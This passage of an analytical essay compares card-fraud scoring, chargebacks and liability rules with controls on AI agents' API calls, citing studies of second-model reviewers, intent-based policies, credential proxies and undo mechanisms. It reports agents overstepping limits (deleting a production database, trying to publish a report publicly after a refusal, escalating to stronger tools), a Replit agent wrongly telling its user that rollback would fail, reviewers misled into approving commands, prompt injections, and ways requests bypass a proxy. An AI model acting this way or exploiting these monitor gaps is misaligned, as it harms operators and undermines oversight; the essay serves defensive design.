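Card fraud scoring depends on four conditions: a standard message format, many comparable events, reliable labels, and a scorer with a stake in the result. API calls by agents only partly meet these conditions.

Every card payment has an amount, a merchant and a time in known fields, so a model trained on grocery purchases can score an order for a phone. API calls have no such common form. The Model Context Protocol gives each call a tool name and arguments, but a field called `id` might identify a calendar entry in one tool and a production database in another. A scorer that uses only the tool's name will often be wrong. In *StepGuard* (2026), a study of a model trained to judge each step an agent takes, 43.6% of false alarms were harmless uses of sensitive tools.

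Payment networks have many similar transactions to compare when looking for fraud. Mastercard says it scores 143 billion a year. An agent's past behavior is a less reliable guide to which calls are suspicious, because what counts as normal changes with each task. Monitoring for changes in behavior also requires records that span many sessions, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that current systems for deploying agents don't keep them.

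Agents with a narrow job are the exception. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns the usual order of an agent's tool calls and the conditions under which it makes them, then flags departures. The paper tests it on two workflows, directing patients to the right clinic and corporate purchasing, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of abnormal runs it found with the share of its alerts that were right, was 0.93 out of 1 for the clinic and 0.96 for purchasing. Abnormal runs would be much rarer in a real clinic, so a larger share of the alerts there would be false.

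The same approach did badly on more varied work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) simulated 12 office users with different habits and inserted hijacked calls into their sessions. Detectors that relied on past behavior caught 7% to 12% of those calls while wrongly flagging 5% of normal events. Checking each call against the user's current request caught 76% at the same false-alarm rate.

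Labeled examples of misuse are also scarce. Card fraud gets labeled when cardholders read their statements and complain, but few people would recognize a bad entry in a list of their agent's API calls, and a leak may leave nothing to notice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a second model approves or refuses its coding agent's actions. To test it, Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions but only 52 real examples of the agent overstepping.

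The fourth condition is that the party approving or refusing an action has a stake in the result. An issuer may have to cover fraud it approves, so it has a reason to pay for good scoring. The service behind an API usually receives a valid credential and has much less to lose by accepting it.

The service that receives an agent's request may be the closest equivalent to a card network. GitHub, for example, receives requests from all its customers in its own standard format, so it has many comparable events. Railway could in principle have noticed that a token PocketOS created for web addresses was suddenly being used to delete a volume. But such a service can't see the task behind a request, and it may not know whether a person or an agent sent it. Banks now face that second problem too.

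### Rare events and false alerts

Even a good scorer produces mostly false alerts when bad events are rare. Let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *d* the share of bad requests the scorer catches and *f* the share of good requests it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are right is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Take a scorer that catches 90% of bad requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of good ones. Out of a million requests, it would produce these results:

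| Bad requests | Caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 1.5 in 10,000 | 135 | 4,999 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

The middle row is close to the real fraud rate for European cards, which The Paypers reports was 0.015% of transactions in early 2023. At that rate, for half the alerts to be right, the scorer could wrongly flag only about one good payment in 7,400. Banks need very accurate models and a mild response to doubtful cases, such as asking for a passcode.

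Studies of agents can make alerts look more reliable than they would be in use, if rogue cases are rarer there. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of agents' behavior, which caught 95.4% of rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. In the test set, 8.1% of cases were rogue, and at that rate about 60% of the judge's alerts would be right. If one case in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be right.

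Nobody has published a reliable rate for agents in general. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how OpenAI uses this review with an example of 10,000 actions. The second agent reviewed 720 of them and refused 7. Some refusals may have been mistaken, and nobody reviewed the other 9,280 actions, but the example suggests a rate far below 8%.

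### The cost of a wrong refusal

How accurate a fraud scorer has to be depends on how much harm its mistakes do. A wrongly declined card embarrasses the cardholder, and the bank may lose the sale to a rival. PaymentsJournal cites a study in which 51% of cardholders who had a payment wrongly declined used another card.

Suppose each false alert costs £5 in lost business or someone's time. At the European rate, the scorer in the table raises 37 false alerts for every fraud it catches, which would cost £185. The average loss from a stolen card number in Britain is £132, so using the scorer would lose money.

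Suppose the same scorer monitors agents, one request in 100,000 is harmful, and each harmful request costs £10,000. The scorer would raise about 556 false alerts for each harmful request it catches. Those alerts would cost about £2,800, which is less than the £10,000 loss, so the scorer would still be worth running. These numbers are invented, but they show that monitoring can be worthwhile even when few alerts are true. An operator worried about losing a database can accept far more false alerts than a bank worried about a £132 purchase.

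A wrong refusal can also be less disruptive for an agent than for a shopper. Anthropic says it typically leads to a single retry, because the agent learns the reason and finds another way to do the task. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals.

When an agent's first attempt fails, the alternative it tries may be worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewing model stopped it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, agents also turned to more powerful tools when ordinary ones failed. For this reason, Anthropic's system stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and asks a person to decide.

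Refusals can also leave a company less protected. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Same Operation, Different Permission* that people frustrated by repeated false denials may switch off the monitor or give the agent broader permissions.

### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic's reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about what the first flagged.

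The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. Together they missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overstepping, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. If one action in 1,000 were bad, about 17% of the system's refusals would be correct, close to the first row of the table above.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

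Auto mode misses far more unauthorized actions when the user's instructions are ambiguous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with tasks that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized (81%) and blocked about 20% of the legitimate ones. Some of the missed actions were probably of a type that auto mode doesn't review, but the miss rate was still 70% for the type it does. The test was built to be hard, so 81% is no better an estimate of everyday performance than 17%.

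OpenAI's reviewer had similar results on easier material. It approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox, and caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands, and warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

Asking the user is the closest equivalent to a bank's challenge, and it seems to work worse than a second model. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it only about 5% of the time. The testers may have been careless because their own projects weren't at risk, and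 Anthropic had an interest in the result because it wanted to make auto mode the default. But the result fits the behavior of real users, who approve 97% of single prompts. Real users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so people may pay more attention when they judge a whole task at once.

Adding reviewers doesn't reliably help. Jing and colleagues tested models on 1,215 requests with known answers under published access rules. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, was right on 99.1% and wrongly approved only one request. A second model whose agreement was also required caught that error but vetoed 171 legitimate requests. In another test, a smaller model failed to give a readable answer in at least 117 of 160 cases. The system blocked the action each time, so a count of blocked attacks would have made the model look strict even though it was failing to answer readably.

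A reviewer also needs to know what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to deploy a project using a particular tool, and the command also overwrote some of the source code. Auto mode allowed the command because it matched the request. The paper's system first ran the command in a sandbox and gave the reviewer a short report of the effects, and the reviewer then blocked it. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. This works for files on the developer's machine, but a local sandbox would have been less useful to PocketOS because the volume was on Railway's servers.

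### Rules that follow the task

In Shavit's system, a language model writes a plan before the agent reads anything an attacker could have altered. The model uses the user's request and the list of available tools to specify which tools the task needs and any limits on how to use them. Ordinary code then compares every call with the plan. In one test, a user asks who is invited to a networking event, and the event's description contains a planted instruction to send an e-mail. Sending e-mail isn't in the plan, so the code blocks it.

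Shavit applied this check to records of an older agent, running on GPT-4o, in a standard set of office tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.7% to 3.3%, but the check also flagged something in 40% of harmless tasks. A looser version, which let the agent read the user's own data freely, blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and let 4.3% of attacks reach a harmful step. The test includes a simpler defense, in which a model chooses the tools in advance. That defense allowed 6.5% of attacks without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. None of 20 attacks succeeded against a newer agent, even without protection, so these results are better evidence of how much the check interferes with harmless tasks than of how much protection it adds now.

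Some operators can write the rules once for all tasks. *LEANGUARD* (2026) enforces a formally verified policy on every tool call. In customer service tests, it stopped 1,702 calls and let no forbidden calls through. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing rules in advance is easy for refunds but not for a coding agent's daily work.

### The credential proxy as scorer

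The credential proxy could do the missing fraud scoring, since it handles every request that uses its credentials. It can identify the calling agent and the credential, and track how often the agent calls. It can also read each request and reply, and refuse a request. A prompt injection that takes over the model doesn't take over the proxy. Liu and colleagues collected their data from a similar position, without access to the agent's instructions or reasoning, so a proxy could probably do useful scoring for an agent with one narrow job.

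For a general-purpose agent, the proxy has no information about what the user wants. Anthropic tried a reviewer that received only the agent's actions, which is roughly what a proxy has. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. An operator can fix this by sending the user's request to the proxy along with the agent's calls. Trusted software must send the request, because a hijacked agent could describe its task however the attacker liked.

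The proxy also has only its operator's data. When a company's agent contacts an attacker's server for the first time, the company has no reason to suspect the address, even if the attacker has used it to steal from ten other companies that week. A card network would have records of those thefts. Proxy vendors with many customers could pool such records, as could model developers. Anthropic already studies flagged sessions from users who have agreed to share their data. Among those from May and June 2026, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

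Shared incident data would help most by supplying more labeled cases. If 100 companies each contributed 52 confirmed cases of overstepping, the uncertainty around a 17% miss rate would shrink to about one percentage point either way. Developers could also learn how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, and therefore which row of the base-rate table applies to them. But the requests contain source code, customer records and private messages, which companies won't readily share with one another. A shared list of hostile addresses is easier to agree on, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where no attacker was involved.

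Premise 4 is therefore true only for operators who build the check themselves. Their reviewer can catch most bad actions, but it compares each action with the user's wishes, whereas a bank relies mainly on billions of past payments. The reviewer can also refuse only requests that pass through the proxy. If an agent finds a forgotten key in a file and its network settings allow a direct connection, the request bypasses the proxy, and only the service that receives it can refuse it.

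## Chargebacks and the undoing of API actions

Even good fraud scoring misses some bad payments, so card networks also have a procedure for taking the money back. Premise 5 is that an operator can similarly undo a bad API call.

### The stages of a chargeback

Suppose a customer pays $180 by card for a coat that never arrives, and the shop ignores the complaints. The dispute runs as follows:

1. The customer complains to the issuer. Adyen's *Dispute timeframes*, documentation from a payment processor, gives a general limit of 120 days. In some cases where delivery comes much later, such as pre-orders and travel, the limit is 540 days from the purchase.
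2. The issuer may give the customer a provisional credit of $180. According to ChargebackWin, a guide for cardholders, the credit becomes permanent if the shop's evidence fails, and the issuer can take it back if the evidence is convincing.
3. The issuer files the dispute under a reason code, a number for the type of complaint. In Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, the code for goods or services that never arrived is 13.1. Another bulletin from Visa lists 10.4 for a type of fraud in remote purchases and 13.7 for cancelled goods or services.
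4. The network moves the money. In Mastercard's system, as the payment company payabl. describes it, the network automatically credits the issuer and debits the shop's bank.
5. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence that the payment was legitimate, such as a signed delivery receipt. If the shop contests the dispute, Mastercard moves the money back to the shop's bank while the issuer reviews the evidence.
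6. If the issuer rejects the evidence, the dispute enters pre-arbitration, in which the two sides exchange arguments once more. If neither gives way, the network makes a final ruling. The losing side in a Mastercard case also pays $500 in fees, according to Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Process*.

Visa (2016) published a diagram of these stages with a time limit for each. Chargebacks911, a company that helps merchants with disputes, gives the same limits for Visa today in its *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide*, and also lists Mastercard's.

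| Stage | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| Customer complains | 120 days | 120 days |
| Shop sends evidence | 30 days | 45 days |
| Issuer starts pre-arbitration | 30 days | 45 days |
| Shop's side replies | 30 days | 30 days |
| One side asks for arbitration | 10 days | 10 days |

A Visa dispute takes about 220 days to reach arbitration if everyone waits until the last day before each deadline. Shops therefore can't be certain for months whether they will keep a payment.

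Chargebacks are possible partly because money is interchangeable. The customer doesn't need the same $180 back, so the network can take it from any money the shop's bank has. The network also knows which banks serve the customer and the shop. Both sides agreed to its rules before the sale, so it can debit the shop's bank first and consider the arguments afterward.

A chargeback reverses only the payment, though. If the customer lied about the coat not arriving, the shop can lose both the coat and the money.

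### Sagas and compensating transactions

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes this kind of repair for long database jobs that tie up parts of a database and keep shorter jobs waiting. It proposes splitting a long job into a sequence of smaller transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, called a saga. The database saves each transaction as it finishes, so other programs can see the result and run between transactions.

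A database can normally cancel an unfinished job without leaving a trace. It can't do this with a saga, because other programs may already have used the early results. Each transaction *T*ᵢ therefore has a compensating transaction *C*ᵢ that makes up for it. If the saga fails after step *j*, the database runs the compensations in reverse order, so the full history is

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

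For example, a travel program books a flight, then a hotel, but finds that no rental car is available. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveler now has no bookings, which is the right outcome, but the airline may keep a fee, and the hotel may have turned away another guest in the meantime. Compensation produces an acceptable state, though not necessarily the original one.

A chargeback is also a compensating transaction. The original payment stays on record, and a second one in the opposite direction makes up for it. An API call can be undone this way only if a second call can make up for the first equally well.

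### Four classes of API action

API actions fall into four classes according to how someone could undo them:

| Class | Example | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible by an opposite call | Closing a bug report | A call that reopens it |
| Restorable from a saved copy | Overwriting a file | A copy from before the change |
| Repairable only by a compensating act | Ordering the wrong part | A return, perhaps with a fee |
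| Beyond recovery | Sending a customer list to a stranger | Nothing works |

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course partway through a task, defines an action *a* as reversible only if there is an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ has the same effect as doing nothing. Closing a bug report nearly meets this definition because the report can be reopened, but the project's members may already have received an e-mail about the closure.

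*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or person doing the repair must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Card payments meet none of these conditions exactly, but chargebacks still work because a financial loss is easy to compensate with money.

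An opposite call can go wrong if someone else has acted since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with Git, which tracks changes to code. A commit saves a set of changes, and a standard command returns to the previous commit. In ordinary cases the command restored everything they measured. But when a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The command also failed during a merge, which combines two lines of work. It restored the files but erased Git's record that a merge was under way.

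An action's class can also depend on details that aren't in its name. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text in a rich editor, which allows formatting. An agent that closes a tab may therefore destroy a user's unsaved writing, depending on the browser and the type of text box.

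*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Its example of compensation is a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification, though the recipients have still read the mistake. The system marks such steps before a user starts a rollback, so that the user does not expect a complete undo.

A disclosure can't be undone, because an outsider who has read a secret still knows it after the agent deletes the message. Even a read-only action can disclose a secret, since a request for a web page can carry a stolen token in the address. Waghmare and Sufi tested several rules on recordings of an agent under attack, including 29 runs in which they could identify the harmful action. A rule that paused the agent before any action that changed data would have caught 18 of the 29 harmful actions. A rule that also treated web requests as possible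 leaks once the agent had read data would have caught all 29.

The same researchers classified 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers. They judged that 333 had no outside effect. Of the other 203, they rated 115 irreversible, 39 hard to recover, 18 repairable by compensation and 31 fully restorable. These are draft ratings that the researchers made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were less reversible and six were more reversible. The shares are therefore rough, and they don't measure how often agents use each tool. But where Sufi's ratings differed, most were less reversible, so the results don't support the assumption that API actions are as easy to reverse as card payments.

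### Undo systems built for agents

Serious research on undo for agents began with *GoEX* (2024), which proposed letting users check an agent's action after it happens. To check an action beforehand, a person has to work out what the code or API call would do. Afterward, they can look at the result and keep it or roll it back. GoEX also limits how much damage an action can do.

*NaSh* (2025), which describes a command line that accepts ordinary language, proposed that services offer a matching undo call for every call that has an effect. The service's reply to the original call would include the conditions for undoing it, such as a deadline. If one service calls others to complete a request, the user gets the earliest of their deadlines. This would be the closest API equivalent to a card network's dispute rules, but each service's developers would have to write the undo routines, and no network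 can force them to.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two later systems that borrow directly from sagas. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions it has taken, and a separate undo agent may reverse them, depending on a measure of severity. POLAR itself looks for a way to undo each call before allowing it and, as Waghmare and Sufi explain, rejects calls that score too low on reversibility. The version its developers evaluated checks the proposed undo against the current state but doesn't fully simulate the state after the action, so an undo that looks possible might still fail.

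*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent itself request a rollback, for example when it keeps repeating steps without progress. The request contains only a reason, and the agent can't use it to change anything. The agent then returns to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. This helps when an agent recognizes its mistake, but a hijacked agent has no incentive to request a rollback.

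These systems are exceptions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that correct only the agent's own memory. Systems that undo effects on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion, were rarer still.

In one of the more informative tests of recovery, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and, in some cases, a simulated colleague edit it afterward. They then tried three ways to remove the agent's edit: restoring the whole saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since, and merging, which is meant to remove the agent's edit and keep everything else.

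| Colleague's later edit | Whole copy | Only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| In another paragraph | Both edits lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| On the same line | Both edits lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

Each method gave the same result on all four test files. The whole-copy method restored the original file every time, but it also destroyed any work a colleague had done on the file since. If the researchers had measured only whether the original was restored, the method would have seemed completely successful. Similarly, in a database test, undoing the creation of a table also deleted a row that someone had added to it later.

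The tests used small, artificial files and let people act only one at a time. Real systems are harder to repair. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists compensation across several concurrent agents as an open problem, because undoing one agent's actions may require changes to another's. It recommends deciding in advance how to compensate for each action, and requiring explicit permission for any action that can't be compensated for.

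An agent's answer is poor evidence of whether recovery is possible. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a production database and told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin later wrote that the rollback had worked. A user should check the service's recovery tools or ask its support staff before accepting the agent's answer.

### The Binance theft

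Some payments can't be reversed either. Push payments have no chargeback, although British banks return much of the money that victims lose. Cryptocurrency transfers are even harder to reverse, as the exchange Binance found when thieves took about $6.3 billion in late October 2026. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group.

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* describes an operation that began in June and involved a fake job interview and malicious software. On October 20, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that the new element was "not that the attacker had AI" but "that the victim did". He considered the other steps conventional, including the reuse of credentials and a deployment permission that was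 too broad. Because using the AI tool was only one step among many, the theft is weak evidence about how dangerous agents are, but much better evidence about what happens when nobody can order a payment reversed.

The day after the theft, Binance said it was working with law enforcement, token issuers and tracing firms to freeze and recover the money, according to CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole* (2026). Whether this worked depended on the currency. Some of the stolen money was in stablecoins, which a company issues and tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that the issuer Tether froze stolen coins on one network 37 minutes after they arrived, and that another issuer, Circle, blocked $823 million. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can freeze them, and EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million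 in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that the thieves converted about $175 million into bitcoin.

About three weeks after the theft, $2.85 billion, or about 45% of the total, was frozen or seized, and another $2.35 billion was still at addresses linked to the thieves. Freezing the money doesn't return it. According to Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026), the US government typically asks a judge to decide who has a legitimate claim to seized funds. An independent investigator put the amount recovered at about $32 million, or 0.5%, and Radar Digital notes that even this money remained blocked. Binance replaced the missing assets with its own funds, which protected its customers but didn't reverse the theft.

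A payment can be reversed when someone controls the record of who owns what and has the authority to correct it. Card networks and stablecoin issuers have some of this control, and bitcoin was designed so that nobody has it. Many services behind APIs have it because they run their own databases. Railway, for example, recovered PocketOS's data after the backups PocketOS could see had disappeared. A service like this can offer a reliable undo for its own records without any agreement with other companies, but it can't recall information that has left its systems.

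### Holds, staged changes, soft deletion and separate backups

Operators can make agents' mistakes easier to undo in several ways, most of which ordinary software already uses.

With a holding period, a system accepts a request but waits before carrying it out. An e-mail program might keep an agent's message for ten minutes before sending it. A hold is especially useful for disclosures, because nobody can recall the message once it is sent. A credential proxy could impose a hold even if the service doesn't offer one, by queuing the request. The agent's software would then have to handle a delayed response.

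A staged change stays separate from the live system until someone approves it. For example, a coding agent can work on its own branch, and an office agent can save a reply as a draft. If the work is bad, the operator can discard it without having to reverse anything.

Soft deletion marks a record as deleted and hides it immediately, but keeps the data for a set time, such as 30 days. During that time, one API call can restore the record. If Railway had treated `volumeDelete` this way, with a visible option to restore, PocketOS could have recovered its data within minutes.

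For actions that overwrite data, the operator needs a backup. No credential the agent can use may give access to the backup, because the agent could then delete both the data and the copy. A company can keep copies in a separate account that no agent can access, directly or through the proxy. Someone should also test a restoration occasionally, since the standard Git command failed only in circumstances that a developer might not think to check.

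The same rule about credentials applies to the other measures. An agent can defeat soft deletion if it can empty the trash, approval requirements if it can approve its own changes, and holds if it can shorten them.

Each measure also needs to last long enough for someone to notice the mistake. Cardholders normally have 120 days to dispute a charge, and many check their statements monthly. If a company checks for missing records only once a quarter, 30 days of soft deletion won't be enough. Old backups contain the missing records but none of the work done since. A company that restores last night's database must re-enter today's bookings, and PocketOS had to re-enter three months of them.

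An operator who takes these precautions can make premise 5 true for most deletions and edits, at least within systems that the company or its suppliers control. It will remain false for disclosed data and delivered messages.

### Whether delay defeats the purpose of an agent

One objection to making agents wait is that people use them because they work quickly without supervision, and an agent that has to wait is hardly better than doing the task by hand.

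This objection is well supported if waiting means asking a person. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody attacked the agent. The rules would have paused 1,904 of the 8,761 calls in those runs. Only 119 of the 770 runs that completed their task would have had no pause, so about 85% would have needed a person at least once, which is more often than most people would accept. A looser rule that paused only for more serious actions would have left 312 of the successful runs uninterrupted, but it would have caught only 9 of the 29 harmful actions. The recordings come from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing benchmark tasks, and they don't show what people would have decided at each pause.

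But an operator can delay an action's effects without stopping the agent. After a soft deletion, the agent continues as if the record were gone. After queuing an e-mail, it can start the next task while the message waits. Saving a copy of a file before an edit usually takes a fraction of a second. The person can review the results later, or only if something goes wrong.

Saved copies alone would have removed few pauses in these recordings. Waghmare and Sufi simulated automatic copies for actions that added text to files, and only 15 of 59 such actions met their conditions. The copies removed one pause from the runs without an attack. Most of the pauses were for other actions, so an operator who wants fewer pauses would also need holds, soft deletion and staged changes.

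Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on what it prevents and what it costs. Let *q* be the chance that an action is harmful, *h* the harm, and *n* the chance that someone notices during the hold. The hold then prevents an average loss of

*q* × *n* × *h*

per action, and it is worth using if waiting costs less than that. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is a mistake that would cost £10,000, and someone would notice half of the mistakes within a day. A one-day hold then saves £5 per deletion on average. Keeping unwanted data for one more day typically costs almost nothing, so the hold is clearly worthwhile. If one customer reply in 1,000 contains an error that costs £100, and someone would notice half of them within an hour, an hour's hold saves only 5p per reply. A customer waiting for an answer would probably mind the delay more than that.

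Some tasks can't be delayed. An agent repairing a website that is down can't hold its changes until tomorrow, and an agent buying the last ticket to a concert will lose it if it waits. Sometimes the agent needs the result of one action before it can take the next, as when it asks a supplier for a price. In these cases the operator has to limit what the agent can do, have a person or a second model check the action immediately, or accept the risk.

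A hold also does nothing if nobody reviews the held actions. Cardholders have a reason to read their statements because the money is theirs. An operator could send users a similar daily list of pending deletions and outgoing messages, short enough to read properly. Since Claude's users reject whole plans far more often than single permission prompts, a list covering a day's work might get more attention than dozens of separate questions. Nobody seems to have tested this with held actions. It would work best for mistakes that stand out, such as deleting a database called "production", and worst for an ordinary-looking message with one confidential sentence in it.

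## Who bears the loss when a credential is misused

After thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026, the exchange covered the loss itself. When nobody can reverse a loss, someone has to bear it, and whoever expects to bear it has a reason to prevent the next one. Premise 6 is that losses from misused agent credentials fall on a party able to prevent them. Card rules meet this premise fairly well for stolen cards, less well for deceived cardholders, and hardly at all for misused API keys.

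### What an American cardholder can lose

Regulation Z, a federal consumer credit rule, protects credit card holders from most of the cost of theft. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, or less if the thief obtained less before the cardholder notified the issuer. The cardholder owes nothing if the thief orders something online with only the card number and other details from the card.

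The issuer has to investigate before it makes the cardholder pay, and under the U.S. Code it bears the burden of proof. Visa and Mastercard also have zero-liability policies, under which most cardholders pay nothing for unauthorized purchases if they take reasonable care and report them promptly. Regulation Z lets a more generous agreement like this override its $50 limit on the cardholder's liability.

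Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Its limits, which eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* lists, rise the longer a customer waits:

| When the customer tells the bank | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card is missing | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorized transfer | As above, plus every later transfer until the customer reports it |

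Suppose a customer learns on Monday that a debit card is missing, and a thief takes $100 on Tuesday. If the customer calls the bank on Wednesday, the customer loses $50. If the customer waits a week and the thief takes another $600 on Friday, the customer loses $500. If the customer also ignores the bank's statements and the thief takes $3,000 after the 60 days are up, the customer can lose that $3,000 as well. The bank can charge the customer the higher amounts only if it shows that an earlier report would have prevented the transfers.

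The liability tiers suit what each side can do. A customer can't improve the bank's fraud scoring, but only the customer knows that a card has gone missing, and reporting it takes only a phone call.

### When the customer gives someone else access

These limits apply only to unauthorized payments. Under Regulation E (CFPB, *§ 1005.2 Definitions*), a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. Regulation Z has a similar test, but also treats a payment as authorized if the person who made it had implied or apparent authority.

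A customer who lends someone a card gets much less protection. If a customer gives a cousin a debit card to buy $40 of groceries and the cousin spends $900, the customer is "fully liable" for the $900 under the commentary on Regulation E. The customer remains liable for further spending until they tell the bank that the cousin may no longer use the card. Regulation Z treats a borrowed credit card the same way.

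Customers who are tricked into giving up their details are better protected. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorized if a fraudster persuades someone to reveal a password and then moves the money.

Neither regulation was written with AI agents in mind. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, so the software can't be the person who exceeded the customer's authority. A bank could argue that the customer made the payment using a tool, or that the customer gave access to the company behind the agent. Under either argument, the customer would probably have to pay for an agent's mistaken purchase.

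Prompt injection is harder to classify. If an attacker makes an agent reveal a card number and then spends with it, the case looks like ordinary theft and the liability limits should apply. If the attacker instead makes the agent send the payment, the attacker never has the card. Regulation E's commentary covers a person who "obtained the access device" through fraud, which doesn't quite describe this attacker. Regulation Z's commentary also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, so a credit card holder has a better argument. Until a court or regulator decides, an agent's user can't count on either reading. A placeholder prevents theft of the card number, where customers' protection is clearest, but it doesn't stop an attacker from making the agent send a payment.

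Businesses have even less protection than consumers. Regulation E covers only consumers. Regulation Z's $50 limit extends to business credit cards, but an organization with ten or more employee cards can agree to different terms with the issuer. A small company is protected if someone steals its credit card but has no similar right if someone steals its API key.

### How issuers, merchants and cardholders share the cost

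The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* reports each party's share of debit card fraud losses, based on a survey of banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Fraud losses were $7.80 per $10,000 spent in 2011 and $17.63 in 2023. Multiplying those totals by each party's share gives the amounts below.

| | Share, 2011 | Loss per $10,000 spent, 2011 | Share, 2023 | Loss per $10,000 spent, 2023 |
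|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | $2.99 | 49.9% | $8.80 |
| Issuers | 59.8% | $4.66 | 28.3% | $4.99 |
| Cardholders | about 2% | $0.15 | 21.8% | $3.84 |

Fraud more than doubled, but issuers' own losses rose by only 7%. Merchants and cardholders absorbed almost all of the increase. The cardholders' share is surprisingly high given the legal limits on their liability. Late reports and claims that banks rejected may explain some of it.

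Part of the merchants' increase came from online shopping, because merchants usually bear the loss from fraud on remote purchases. Another part probably came from the EMV liability shift, named after the standard for chip cards. Issuers had usually paid when a criminal used a counterfeit card in an American shop. From October 2015, the shop's side paid instead if the card had a chip that the shop's terminal couldn't read, but the issuer still paid if it hadn't put a chip in the card. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) calls the change "a powerful incentive to upgrade". A shop could avoid the new liability by buying a terminal that read chips.

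### Anderson's comparison of cash machines

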